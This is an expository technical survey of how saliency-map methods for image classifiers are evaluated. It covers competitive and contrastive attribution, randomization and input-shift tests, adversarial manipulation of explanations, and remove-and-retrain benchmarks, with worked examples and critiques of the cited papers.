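Input×Gradient (IxG) does badly in the randomization tests when viewers ignore the signs of its scores, because the photograph stays visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed a fix in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. They compute a map for every label, then remove from the chosen label's map each pixel on which another label has a more extreme score. They call the result Competitive Gradient⊙Input (CGI).

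### Many maps of one digit

Gupta and Arora got the idea from comparing the maps that one image produces for different labels. They adapted AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, to grey images, trained it on MNIST digits, and gave it a handwritten 3. The 3 was clearly visible in the IxG map of every label they show. The map for "7" had positive scores where a 7 would have ink and negative scores where it would have none, and the map for "5" had the same pattern for a 5. Many pixels that a person would call irrelevant had positive scores in all the maps. They found similar results with ImageNet photographs.

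A pixel that scores about the same for every label can't explain why the network classified the image as "3" rather than "7". Comparing scores across labels makes sense only if they are in the same units. Gupta and Arora rely on completeness to put all the scores in units of the logit, and they describe a pixel's score for a label as its "vote" for that label.

IxG is exactly complete, meaning that a label's pixel scores sum to its logit, only in ReLU networks without biases. VGG-19, the ImageNet classifier in Gupta and Arora's experiments, has biases. For one randomly selected image, they plotted each label's logit against the sum of its pixel scores and found a roughly straight line, though they acknowledge that they have no theory to explain it. Even when the scores sum exactly to the logit, an individual pixel's score may be wrong.

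### How a label wins a pixel

Let *s<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>* be the IxG score of pixel *i* for label *c*, and let *y* be the chosen label. CGI keeps the chosen label's score in two cases and otherwise sets the pixel to zero:

$$\mathrm{CGI}_i = \begin{cases} s_i^{y} & \text{if } s_i^{y} > 0 \text{ and } s_i^{y} \ge s_i^{c} \text{ for every } c \\ s_i^{y} & \text{if } s_i^{y} < 0 \text{ and } s_i^{y} \le s_i^{c} \text{ for every } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

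So the label wins a pixel if it has the highest score there and that score is positive, or if it has the lowest score and that score is negative. Here is an example with four pixels and three labels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen label | 5 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| Rival A | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Rival B | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| CGI map | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

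The chosen label wins pixels 1 and 4 because it has the highest positive score at each. It loses pixel 2 because rival A has a higher score of 4, and pixel 3 because its own score of −2 is negative but not the lowest. The CGI map sums to 6 while the logit is 7, so competition does not preserve exact completeness.

Gupta and Arora would say that pixel 2 effectively favors rival A, because it contributes 3 of the 7 units in the chosen label's logit but 4 units to rival A's logit, which totals only 2. The same reasoning doesn't justify deleting pixel 3, which lowers the chosen label's logit by 2 and rival A's by 3, and so helps the chosen label against its closest competitor.

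The paper doesn't mention that a pixel's value can't affect which label wins that pixel. The value is a common factor in all the labels' scores there. Whether it is positive or negative, the chosen label wins exactly when its derivative is positive and the largest, or negative and the smallest. The brightness of the photograph therefore affects only how strongly a surviving pixel shows. This fixes part of what went wrong with IxG.

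A drawback is that every rival label counts equally, however improbable it is. Suppose the example had a fourth label with scores (6, −40, 0, 0). Its logit would be −34, so its probability would be practically zero. It would still win pixel 1, and the CGI map would become (0, 0, 0, 1), although the network's prediction had not changed. An ImageNet classifier has 999 rival labels, most with negligible probabilities, and any of them can remove a pixel from the map. CGI also needs a gradient for every label, which takes 1,000 backward passes, compared with one for IxG.

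### Why a random network's map goes nearly blank

Gupta and Arora argue that in a randomized network with *k* labels, each label is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so competition deletes the pixel with probability 1 − 1/*k*. This argument leaves out the second way a label can win. The paper doesn't give the full probability, but it takes only a few steps to work out.

Assume that the *k* scores at a pixel are independent draws from one continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero. The highest score is positive unless all *k* scores are negative, which has probability 2<sup>−k</sup>. Each label is equally likely to hold the highest score, so the chosen label wins this way with probability (1 − 2<sup>−k</sup>)/*k*. By symmetry, it has the same chance of winning with the lowest score, and it can't do both. Therefore

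$$\Pr(\text{pixel survives}) = \frac{2}{k}\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right)$$

This is about 20 per cent for 10 labels and 0.2 per cent for 1,000, twice what the simpler account gives. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 scores, since each of a pixel's three colour values competes separately. With 1,000 labels, only about 300 of them would survive.

Randomizing the top layer is enough to make the assumption true. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features below, so its derivative with respect to a pixel is the same weighted sum of the features' derivatives. If the weights are independent, identically distributed and symmetric, the labels' scores are too, however good the features are.

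A cruder bound needs no assumption about randomness. Ties aside, at most two labels can keep their scores at any pixel, the one with the highest score and the one with the lowest. Each of the *k* maps therefore keeps, on average, at most 2/*k* of its scores. Once a network's predictions are no better than chance, the label being explained has no advantage over the others, so its map should be about as empty as the average one. This applies even if the random weights are in a middle layer and the top layer is intact.

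### Why a trained network's map might survive

According to Gupta and Arora, competition doesn't also blank the map of a trained network, because the chosen label's gradient is correlated with the image. By completeness, the products of gradient and pixel value sum to the logit, and the chosen label's logit is much higher than the others, often two or four times as high.

They illustrate this with a model they call simplistic. The image *x* and the chosen label's gradient *g*<sub>1</sub> are random vectors with *n* coordinates, constrained so that *g*<sub>1</sub>·*x* ≥ δ, where δ represents the logit. On real data, they found δ between 0.1 and 0.2 for the chosen label. For two unrelated vectors with 10,000 coordinates, the product would be only about 0.01.

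A rival label has gradient *g*<sub>2</sub>. The first half of the coordinates stands for features that both labels respond to, such as sharp edges. On that half, the two gradients are *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, and *h*<sub>1</sub>·*h*<sub>2</sub> is at least ½. The second halves are unrelated. If each half has length 1, the condition on *x* makes it approximately (δ/2)*g*<sub>1</sub> plus noise, so when *h*<sub>1</sub>·*h*<sub>2</sub> = ½ the shared half contributes

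$$(h_1, 0)\cdot x \approx \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad (h_2, 0)\cdot x \approx \frac{\delta}{4}$$

to the two logits. The remaining question is how much of the chosen label's total survives the competition. Gupta and Arora answered it by simulation, averaging 100 samples. At least *c*<sub>1</sub>δ/2 survived from the shared half and *c*<sub>2</sub>δ/2 from the other, where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are constants. Because winning depends only on the gradients, one can also calculate the constants for normally distributed coordinates, and they come to about 0.80 and 0.91.

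The paper proves only that IxG is complete for bias-free ReLU networks. The rest of its argument is a sketch and a simulation with one rival label. With 999 rivals whose gradients are independent of the chosen label's, the same model would keep 0.2 per cent of the pixels, just as in a random network, and those pixels would account for about 2 per cent of the logit. A larger δ would not increase the number of pixels kept, because δ describes how the gradient relates to the image, and the image does not affect which label wins a pixel.

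Gupta and Arora add that each label's score may depend on only a small share of the pixels. If that share is 20 per cent, two labels compete on only 4 per cent of the image. This argument also covers only two labels. With ten, the chance that none of the other nine labels' scores depends on a given pixel is 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or 13 per cent, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. If CGI maps of trained ImageNet classifiers are readable, the reasons must be ones that Gupta and Arora's model doesn't include.

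### The experiments

Gupta and Arora judged CGI maps comparable in quality to IxG maps for photographs classified by a trained VGG-19. They then randomized the network's layers and compared the two methods' maps for a photograph of a bird. When they randomized any single layer, the CGI map became almost blank, while the IxG map still showed the bird. The result was the same when they displayed absolute values. In the cascading test, the CGI map was almost blank as soon as the top layer was randomized, while the IxG map still showed the bird after several blocks had been randomized.

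They also added competition to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), using the same algorithm with LRP scores in place of IxG scores. On VGG-16, the ordinary LRP map still showed the bird's structure after several blocks of the network were randomized. Competitive LRP removed much of that structure but, by their description, not all of it.

Gupta and Arora don't name the LRP rule they used, and the effect of competition depends heavily on it. Under the epsilon rule in a bias-free ReLU network, competitive LRP is the same as CGI. Under the z-plus rule, maps that have converged as Sixt and colleagues describe differ between labels only in scale. The label with the highest positive logit then wins every pixel, so competition deletes nothing from its map. Competition would also leave both z-plus maps of the earlier two-pixel network unchanged.

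For the data randomization test, they trained the MNIST network on shuffled labels to more than 98 per cent accuracy and computed maps for an image of a 3. The digit was still visible in the IxG map but not in the CGI map. Yona and Greenfeld's objection to this test applies here, because an accurate map might still show the 3. Gupta and Arora's theory also predicts a sensible map for any label with a large enough logit, but they don't report the logit for this image.

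The evidence is all example pictures, with no similarity scores over a dataset. Scores would not have helped much with the main difficulty, which is that the blank maps follow from counting the labels and would appear however good or bad the original map was. For example, a rule could show the guided backpropagation (GBP) map when the classifier's top probability exceeds 50 per cent, and a blank square otherwise. This rule would pass the test, because a classifier reduced to guessing among 1,000 classes would nearly always get the blank square. But the map it shows for the trained network would still be a GBP map, with all its faults.

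The readable map from the trained network is more informative than the blank ones because it shows that the chosen label wins many more pixels than an average label does, which counting alone doesn't guarantee. Gupta and Arora don't say how many more, or whether the surviving pixels are the ones the network used. Keeping the same number of pixels in the maps before and after randomization would separate the effect of competition from the effect of having fewer pixels. Gupta and Arora themselves suggest that the existing tests disrupt networks too much and that someone should devise subtler ones.

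No other group seems to have published an evaluation of CGI. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues later turned to criteria based on masking the image.

### Adding the same function to every logit

IxG has another weakness that competition removes only in part. The softmax turns differences between logits into probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added number can be any function *g* of the image:

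$$\tilde f_c(x) = f_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde f_c(x) = \nabla f_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

The new network has the same training loss as the original and assigns each image the same probabilities, but the gradient of each logit has changed by ∇*g*, which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

In the IxG maps, *g* adds the same amount to every label's score at a given pixel. Suppose that in the four-pixel example *g* adds −6 at pixel 1, −2 at pixel 4 and nothing elsewhere. A weighted sum of the pixel values can do this, so the maps remain complete. The chosen label's scores become (−1, 3, −2, −1), rival A's (−5, 4, −3, −2) and rival B's (−6, −1, 1, −4). The logits fall from 7, 2 and −2 to −1, −6 and −10, but the chosen label's probability stays at 99.3 per cent. The CGI map, however, changes from (5, 0, 0, 1) to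 all zeros. The chosen label still has the highest scores at pixels 1 and 4, but they are now negative, and CGI keeps a negative score only if it is the lowest at that pixel.

The order of the labels at each pixel doesn't depend on *g*. If the chosen label is neither highest nor lowest at a pixel, CGI gives that pixel zero for every *g*. If it is highest, the pixel can appear only with a positive score, and if it is lowest, only with a negative one. A positive score in a CGI map therefore always means that the chosen label scores higher than every other label at that pixel. Whether the pixel appears and how bright it is do depend on *g*, because CGI shows the chosen label's raw score after comparing the labels.

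Trained networks can have a function common to all logits, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and so training doesn't determine this function. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that gradient maps nevertheless look structured because the logits also act as a model of what images of each class look like. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, training a network to make this implicit model fit the data better improved its gradient maps, and making the fit worse made them worse. Under this hypothesis, the function common to all logits describes how typical an image is overall, regardless of its class. That would be consistent with the 3 that appeared in the maps for "5" and "7".

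### Subtracting the other labels' maps

Subtracting one label's scores from another's removes *g* completely. Some methods do this instead of making labels compete. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already applied subtraction to LRP before Gupta and Arora's paper. (Both papers abbreviate their method as CLRP, for contrastive LRP here and competitive LRP in Gupta and Arora's.)

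Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class, say "zebra", and another for "not zebra". It makes the second map either by spreading the zebra logit evenly over all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the zebra weights in the top layer. It then subtracts the second map from the first and replaces negative results with zero. For photographs containing both zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP gave almost the same map for both classes, while the contrastive version highlighted the right animal for each.

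The measurements were less clear. Gu and colleagues covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around the highest-scoring point of each map and recorded how far the activation for the correct class fell. On AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions. On VGG-16, it was 0.371 for LRP and 0.384 and 0.391 for the contrastive versions. GBP, whose maps hardly depend on the class, produced a larger drop on VGG-16, 0.448, so the size of the drop evidently depends on something besides class sensitivity. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that their maps for similar classes are still similar.

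Gu and colleagues used the z-plus rule in all but the first layer, and Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting the maps does not resolve the rule's convergence problem. If two maps have nearly the same pattern and the same sum, their difference is a small remainder, which the display scales to full brightness. The zebra pictures suggest that the remainder can contain class information, but the backward pass has still lost most of that information.

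Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give a small example in which penalties from other classes cancel relevance that a unit should have received, leaving the relevance on the wrong input. Their method starts LRP from the gradient of the softmax probability, so that other classes with higher probabilities count for more.

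In 2022, Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, extended weighting of this kind to gradient-based methods in general. They compare three ways to subtract. Mean contrast subtracts the average of all the rivals' maps, max contrast subtracts the map of the rival with the highest logit, and weighted contrast subtracts an average in which each rival's weight is its share of the remaining probability. Weighted contrast turns out to be the gradient of the probability itself, up to a positive factor. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of the chosen class *t*, the chain rule gives

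$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t(1-p_t)\left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\frac{\partial f_s}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

so one backward pass from the softmax output is enough. Applied to the four-pixel example, the three contrasts give the same map with and without *g*:

| Map | Original network | After adding *g* |
|---|---|---|
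| IxG | (5, 3, −2, 1) | (−1, 3, −2, −1) |
| CGI | (5, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Mean contrast | (4.5, 1.5, −1, 2) | same |
| Max contrast | (4, −1, 1, 1) | same |
| Weighted contrast | (4.02, −0.91, 0.93, 1.04) | same |

Weighted contrast also gives pixel 3 a positive score, because the pixel counts against rival A more than against the chosen label. The improbable fourth label that removed pixel 1 from the CGI map would barely affect weighted contrast.

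Gupta and Arora report in a footnote, without details, that gradients of the softmax outputs did not produce good methods. Wang and Wang got better results, although one of their tests was almost certain to succeed. They moved every pixel slightly in the direction of its score and found that weighted contrast raised the probability more than the ordinary gradient did, which is expected because weighted contrast is the gradient of the probability.

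Another of their experiments is stronger evidence. They took photographs of birds for which VGG-16 gave appreciable probability to two species, and blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM scored positively for the less probable one. That species' share of the pair's combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.78 with the weighted version. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and got 0.46 and 0.76. They could not reproduce the look of the published heat maps, and they found errors in the equations for the pixel-moving test and a wrongly reported step limit.

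Wang and Wang did not compare their method with CGI. Subtraction lacks one advantage of competition, because a weighted contrast of IxG maps still multiplies the image by a difference of gradients. If the top layer is random, that difference is random too, and the unsigned map is again a speckled copy of the photograph.

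## Tests that change the input image

Unlike randomization tests, which change the network, these tests keep the network the same and change the image. Some alter the image in a way that shouldn't affect the explanation and check whether the map stays the same. Others delete the pixels that a map highlights and check how much worse the classifier performs.

### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that compute the same thing from differently coded images. The first takes MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values run from −1 to 0. In general, if they add a constant *m* to every image, they also change the bias *b* of each first-layer unit with weights *w* to *b* − *w*·*m*:

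$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

Every unit then has the same activation as before, so the logits and their gradients are the same too. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the saliency map should not change either, a requirement they call input invariance.

A logit that is a weighted sum of two pixels, with weights (2, −1), can show which maps meet the requirement. In the middle column of the table, both pixels are lowered by 1, and in the last column, only the first pixel is raised by 1.

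| | Original | Both pixels −1 | First pixel +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Bias | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Logit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| IxG, and Integrated Gradients from zero | (2, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (4, −0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients from the darkest value | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (4, −0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients from a baseline shifted by *m* | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |

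The gradient depends only on the weights here, so it stays the same, but Input×Gradient (IxG) multiplies it by the changed pixel values. Lowering both pixels reduces the first pixel's score to zero and reverses the sign of the second's, although the network computes the same function of the picture.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on the baseline. A baseline of zero is a black image in the original coding and a white one after the shift, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a uniform image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. With this baseline, the method passes when every pixel shifts by the same amount but fails when *m* is a checkerboard, because a uniform image no longer corresponds to black. If the baseline shifts by *m* along with the images, the differences between image and baseline and the gradients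 along the path stay the same, so Integrated Gradients passes for any *m*. The failures therefore come from using a baseline that no longer represents the same image, and a user can avoid them by choosing the baseline again whenever the coding changes.

The MNIST maps, made on a network with three layers of 1,024 units and 98.3 per cent accuracy, behaved as the table shows. The tested version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) failed in the same way as IxG. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged. PatternAttribution passed every time because it relies on how the pixels vary together across the dataset, which adding a constant doesn't change.

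Kindermans and colleagues could even choose what the map would show. To make the IxG map of one digit equal a picture *s*, they solved (*x* + *m*)·*g* = *s* for *m*, pixel by pixel, where *g* is the gradient. They used a hand-drawn cat as *s* and limited *m* to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. A cat appeared in the maps from IxG, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline they tested. A wrong explanation of a sound recording or a text would be harder to spot than a cat, and an ordinary difference in preprocessing could cause such an error.

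Guided backpropagation (GBP) passes the input-shift test because the shift changes neither the weights nor which units are active. The test can therefore reveal a badly chosen baseline, but not a map that ignores the class.

### Changes too small to see

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. They searched for alterations that changed the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. One search lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third search moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck.

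Ghorbani and colleagues tested the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate. But even moving every pixel up or down by 8 at random (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255) left less than 30 per cent overlap, on average, between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. The maps look more stable than that figure suggests, because the random changes reportedly altered only small patches of a map and did not substantially change its overall shape.

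They explain the fragility by the number of pixels and the curvature of the network's output. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by approximately *H*δ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. Their simplest example is a score *S*(*x*) = *g*(*w*·*x*), where *g* is a curved function. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each pixel's gradient changes by the fraction

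$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

where ‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute weights. If *w* has length 1 and *d* entries of equal size, this sum is √*d*, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This fits their finding that maps of CIFAR-10 images were harder to change. But the fraction is the same for every pixel, so the pattern of the map doesn't change at all, and rescaling the map would undo the effect. To change the pattern, a network needs at least two hidden units whose influence changes by different amounts.

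Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, could make a photograph's map imitate that of a different photograph. If *h* is the map, *t* the target map and *f* the network's output, they looked for an altered image *x̃* that minimizes

$$\|h(\tilde x) - t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(\tilde x) - f(x)\|^2$$

where γ sets how strongly to penalize a change in the output. They tried this on VGG-16 with 100 images for each of six methods: the gradient map, IxG, Integrated Gradients, GBP, PatternAttribution and a version of LRP that mostly uses the z-plus rule. All six produced maps that closely resembled the targets. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. In one example, a picture of a dog got the map of a cat. The success with GBP also limits how literally one can say that GBP redraws the input, since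 a plain copy of a dog could not look like a cat's map.

Their explanation concerns the surface formed by all the images that give the same output. The gradient at any image is perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way without changing the output. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at creases, where units switch on or off. To get a surface without creases, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a softplus function, which has a rounded corner:

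$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta t}\right)$$

A smaller β makes the corner rounder. They proved that the gradient of a softplus network, scaled to length 1, can change by at most β*C* times the distance travelled along the surface, as long as the gradient never gets too close to zero. Here *C* is a constant that depends on the network. As β goes to infinity, softplus becomes a ReLU and the bound disappears. When the input to a unit moves from −0.01 to 0.01, for example, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5025.

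They therefore suggest keeping the ReLU network for predictions but using softplus, with β around 1, to compute the map. Lowering β recovered the original maps of manipulated images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and they prove that the two are equivalent for a single ReLU unit with a particular kind of noise. Softplus needs only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but these attacks worked much less well.

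The smoothed map no longer describes the network that made the prediction. As β approaches zero, the slope of each softplus unit approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the image, so a network without max pooling would give every image the same gradient map. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns more generally that minimizing sensitivity can produce a trivial, constant explanation. A β of 1 is much less extreme, but Dombrowski and colleagues report that at low β the gradient map starts to resemble the GBP and LRP maps. Those maps hardly depend on the top layers, so some of the added stability may come from losing information about the class.

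### Whether an unstable map is wrong

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that their results don't show that the methods are broken. The gradient map correctly gives the network's slope at both the original and the altered image, and the two slopes differ. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) also says that instability can be either a failure or a desirable property, because explanations that describe only a small neighbourhood of an image should vary more.

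*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a version of this argument. If tiny changes to an input can make a model's output jump by arbitrarily large amounts, any explanation that tracks the model locally must also be unstable. The theorem doesn't cover the attacks above, where the output stayed almost constant and only the slope changed. The defence works for someone who wants to know the slope, but not for someone asking why the network predicted "dog", because the prediction and its confidence were almost the same for both images.

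A saliency map is expected to change when the predicted class changes, so *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) measures stability only on images that keep their top class. It uses about 70,000 images and five visible changes: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brighter pixels, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. The table gives the average results for ImageNet. GradientSHAP is related to Integrated Gradients but samples its gradients at random. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the network's outputs.

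| Method | Structural similarity | Rank agreement | Overlap of top 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 |

Rank agreement is the Spearman correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no correlation. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a Spearman correlation of only about 0.21.

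Grad-CAM also came first on the other two datasets, COCO and CIFAR-10. However, the benchmark compares the maps position by position without rotating or shifting them back. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right and its map moves with it, the benchmark counts this as instability. This error is smaller for a coarse, smooth map like Grad-CAM's than for a detailed one, so part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from the way the maps were compared.

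The reported shares of images that kept their class are also hard to reconcile. Across all models and datasets, the highest shares were 88.1 per cent for rotation, 0.6 for shifting, 9.0 for brightness, 94.4 for noise and 11.7 for compression. With these maximums, no dataset could average more than about 41 per cent over the five changes, but the paper reports an average of 63.3 per cent for ImageNet. Some of these figures must cover fewer conditions than the paper states.

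Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that a saliency method can be stable without being faithful, since one that always highlights the same irrelevant pixels would be perfectly stable. Checking whether the highlighted pixels affect the model's prediction requires a different kind of test.

### Removing pixels and retraining

If a saliency map is correct, deleting its highest-scoring pixels should reduce the classifier's accuracy more than deleting other pixels. But the classifier was not trained on images with deleted pixels, so its accuracy may drop even if those pixels were unimportant.

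Hooker and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), dealt with this by retraining. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

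Because the new network was trained on altered images, low accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information, not that the images were unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed. In a check on artificial data, accuracy did not fall until 75 per cent of the features had been removed, when removal reached the informative ones.

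Many popular saliency methods did no better than random removal. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) found that the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did worse than random on the small image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 when 90 per cent of the pixels were removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that on CIFAR-10, when pixels were removed according to GBP or Integrated Gradients, accuracy stayed level until 70 per cent were gone. Grad-CAM did better in the same experiment.

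These results are less damning than they look because ROAR tests a new network, which may rely on different evidence from the network the maps explain. Suppose every dog in a dataset is on a lead and the original network recognizes the dogs by their heads. A faithful map highlights the heads. When the heads are removed, the new network can learn to look for leads, and the accuracy may not fall at all. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are gone.

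### What else retraining distorts

Cai and colleagues identify another problem, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image. These pixels often lie on the object. Their scores are negative because they are stronger evidence for another class, but they still carry information about the chosen class, and the new network learns to use it once the highest-scoring pixels are gone. If the map explains the softmax probability, a pixel can have a negative score for a class whose logit it raises, because it raises another class's logit more.

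The outline of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map highlights a bird and the test paints those pixels a uniform colour, the hole is shaped like a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, and reports that the masks leaked class information. The paper suggests filling each hole with noisy estimates of the missing pixels instead of a fixed value, which makes the outline harder to detect.

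*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR, and the version with filled holes, have a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. The CIFAR-10 experiment also suggests such a bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* suggests that Grad-CAM did well because its maps are smooth, and one of the paper's methods matched Grad-CAM after smoothing. The bias may arise because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can guess the scattered pixels removed by a speckled map more easily than the whole regions removed by a smooth one.

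To avoid the sign issue, Cai and colleagues reverse the test and keep the highest-scoring pixels. If the map is good, the new network should have high accuracy. Instead of retraining the whole network, they fine-tune only the classifier's final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time. This is about 100 times faster, and it leaves most of the original network unchanged, so the network is less able to learn new evidence. In a complementary test, they remove the pixels with the largest absolute scores first.

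The table below gives the area between the two accuracy curves as the share of deleted pixels rises from 10 to 90 per cent. A larger number means the map better separates useful pixels from useless ones. The last two columns are both for ImageNet, and Swin-T is a transformer rather than a convolutional network.

| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.01 | −1.44 | −0.41 | 2.84 | −5.02 |
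| SmoothGrad | 39.48 | 5.24 | 0.92 | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| IxG | – | – | – | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.48 | 20.03 | 21.67 | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | – | – | – | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Cai and colleagues take these results as support for their tests, because Integrated Gradients has the best theoretical grounding and so should perform best. This argument is partly circular, since it assumes that the method with the best theoretical grounding is the best method, which is one of the things a test is supposed to check.

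Integrated Gradients may also have an advantage, because the tests replace removed pixels with the same baseline that the method uses, and removing a pixel that is already at the baseline changes nothing. On MNIST, this could favour any map multiplied by the image, because such maps give the black background a score of zero. Comparing the methods with an image multiplied by random numbers would show how much this matters, but the tests compare them only with a random ranking of the pixels. The gradient map has a disadvantage, because it measures the effect of small changes and deleting a pixel is often a large change.

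The transformer result counts against Integrated Gradients despite these advantages. One possible cause is that opposing effects cancel along the straight path. For the function (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is zero along the whole path, and both inputs score zero even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which would explain why the smoothed version did so much better.

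In an extended version, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), Cai and colleagues suggest combining the original ROAR with its reverse. For a good map, accuracy should be higher after removing the lowest-scoring pixels than after removing the highest-scoring ones. A test called DiffROAR uses the same comparison.

### Masks that justify the wrong label

Gupta and colleagues do not retrain the network. They say that image classifiers generally continue to work on masked images, but they object to treating an unchanged prediction as proof that the highlighted part caused it. Even if a classifier still predicts "ship" when it sees only the highlighted part of a picture, someone might also be able to find a mask of the same picture that makes it predict "cat".

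They found such masks for CIFAR-10 images of a ship and a bird. On the full images, the network gave the correct labels a probability of at least 99 per cent, and gave "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird at most 0.001 per cent. Masks optimized for these wrong labels raised their average probabilities to about 18 per cent for "cat" and 71 per cent for "frog". The masks only replace pixels with grey, but the positions of the grey pixels can themselves carry a signal.

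Gupta and colleagues therefore ask a saliency method for two properties, with names borrowed from logic. Completeness means that the method can justify a label the network considers probable, and soundness means that it can't justify an improbable one. (This completeness has nothing to do with pixel scores that sum to the logit.) Let *f*(*x*, *a*) be the network's probability for label *a* on the full image. Let *g*(*x*, *a*) be its average probability when the image shows only the top-ranked pixels of the map for *a*, averaged over every possible number of pixels. Leaving out small thresholds that handle very low probabilities, the scores are

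$$\text{completeness} = \min\!\left(\frac{g(x,a)}{f(x,a)},\,1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\!\left(\frac{f(x,a)}{g(x,a)},\,1\right)$$

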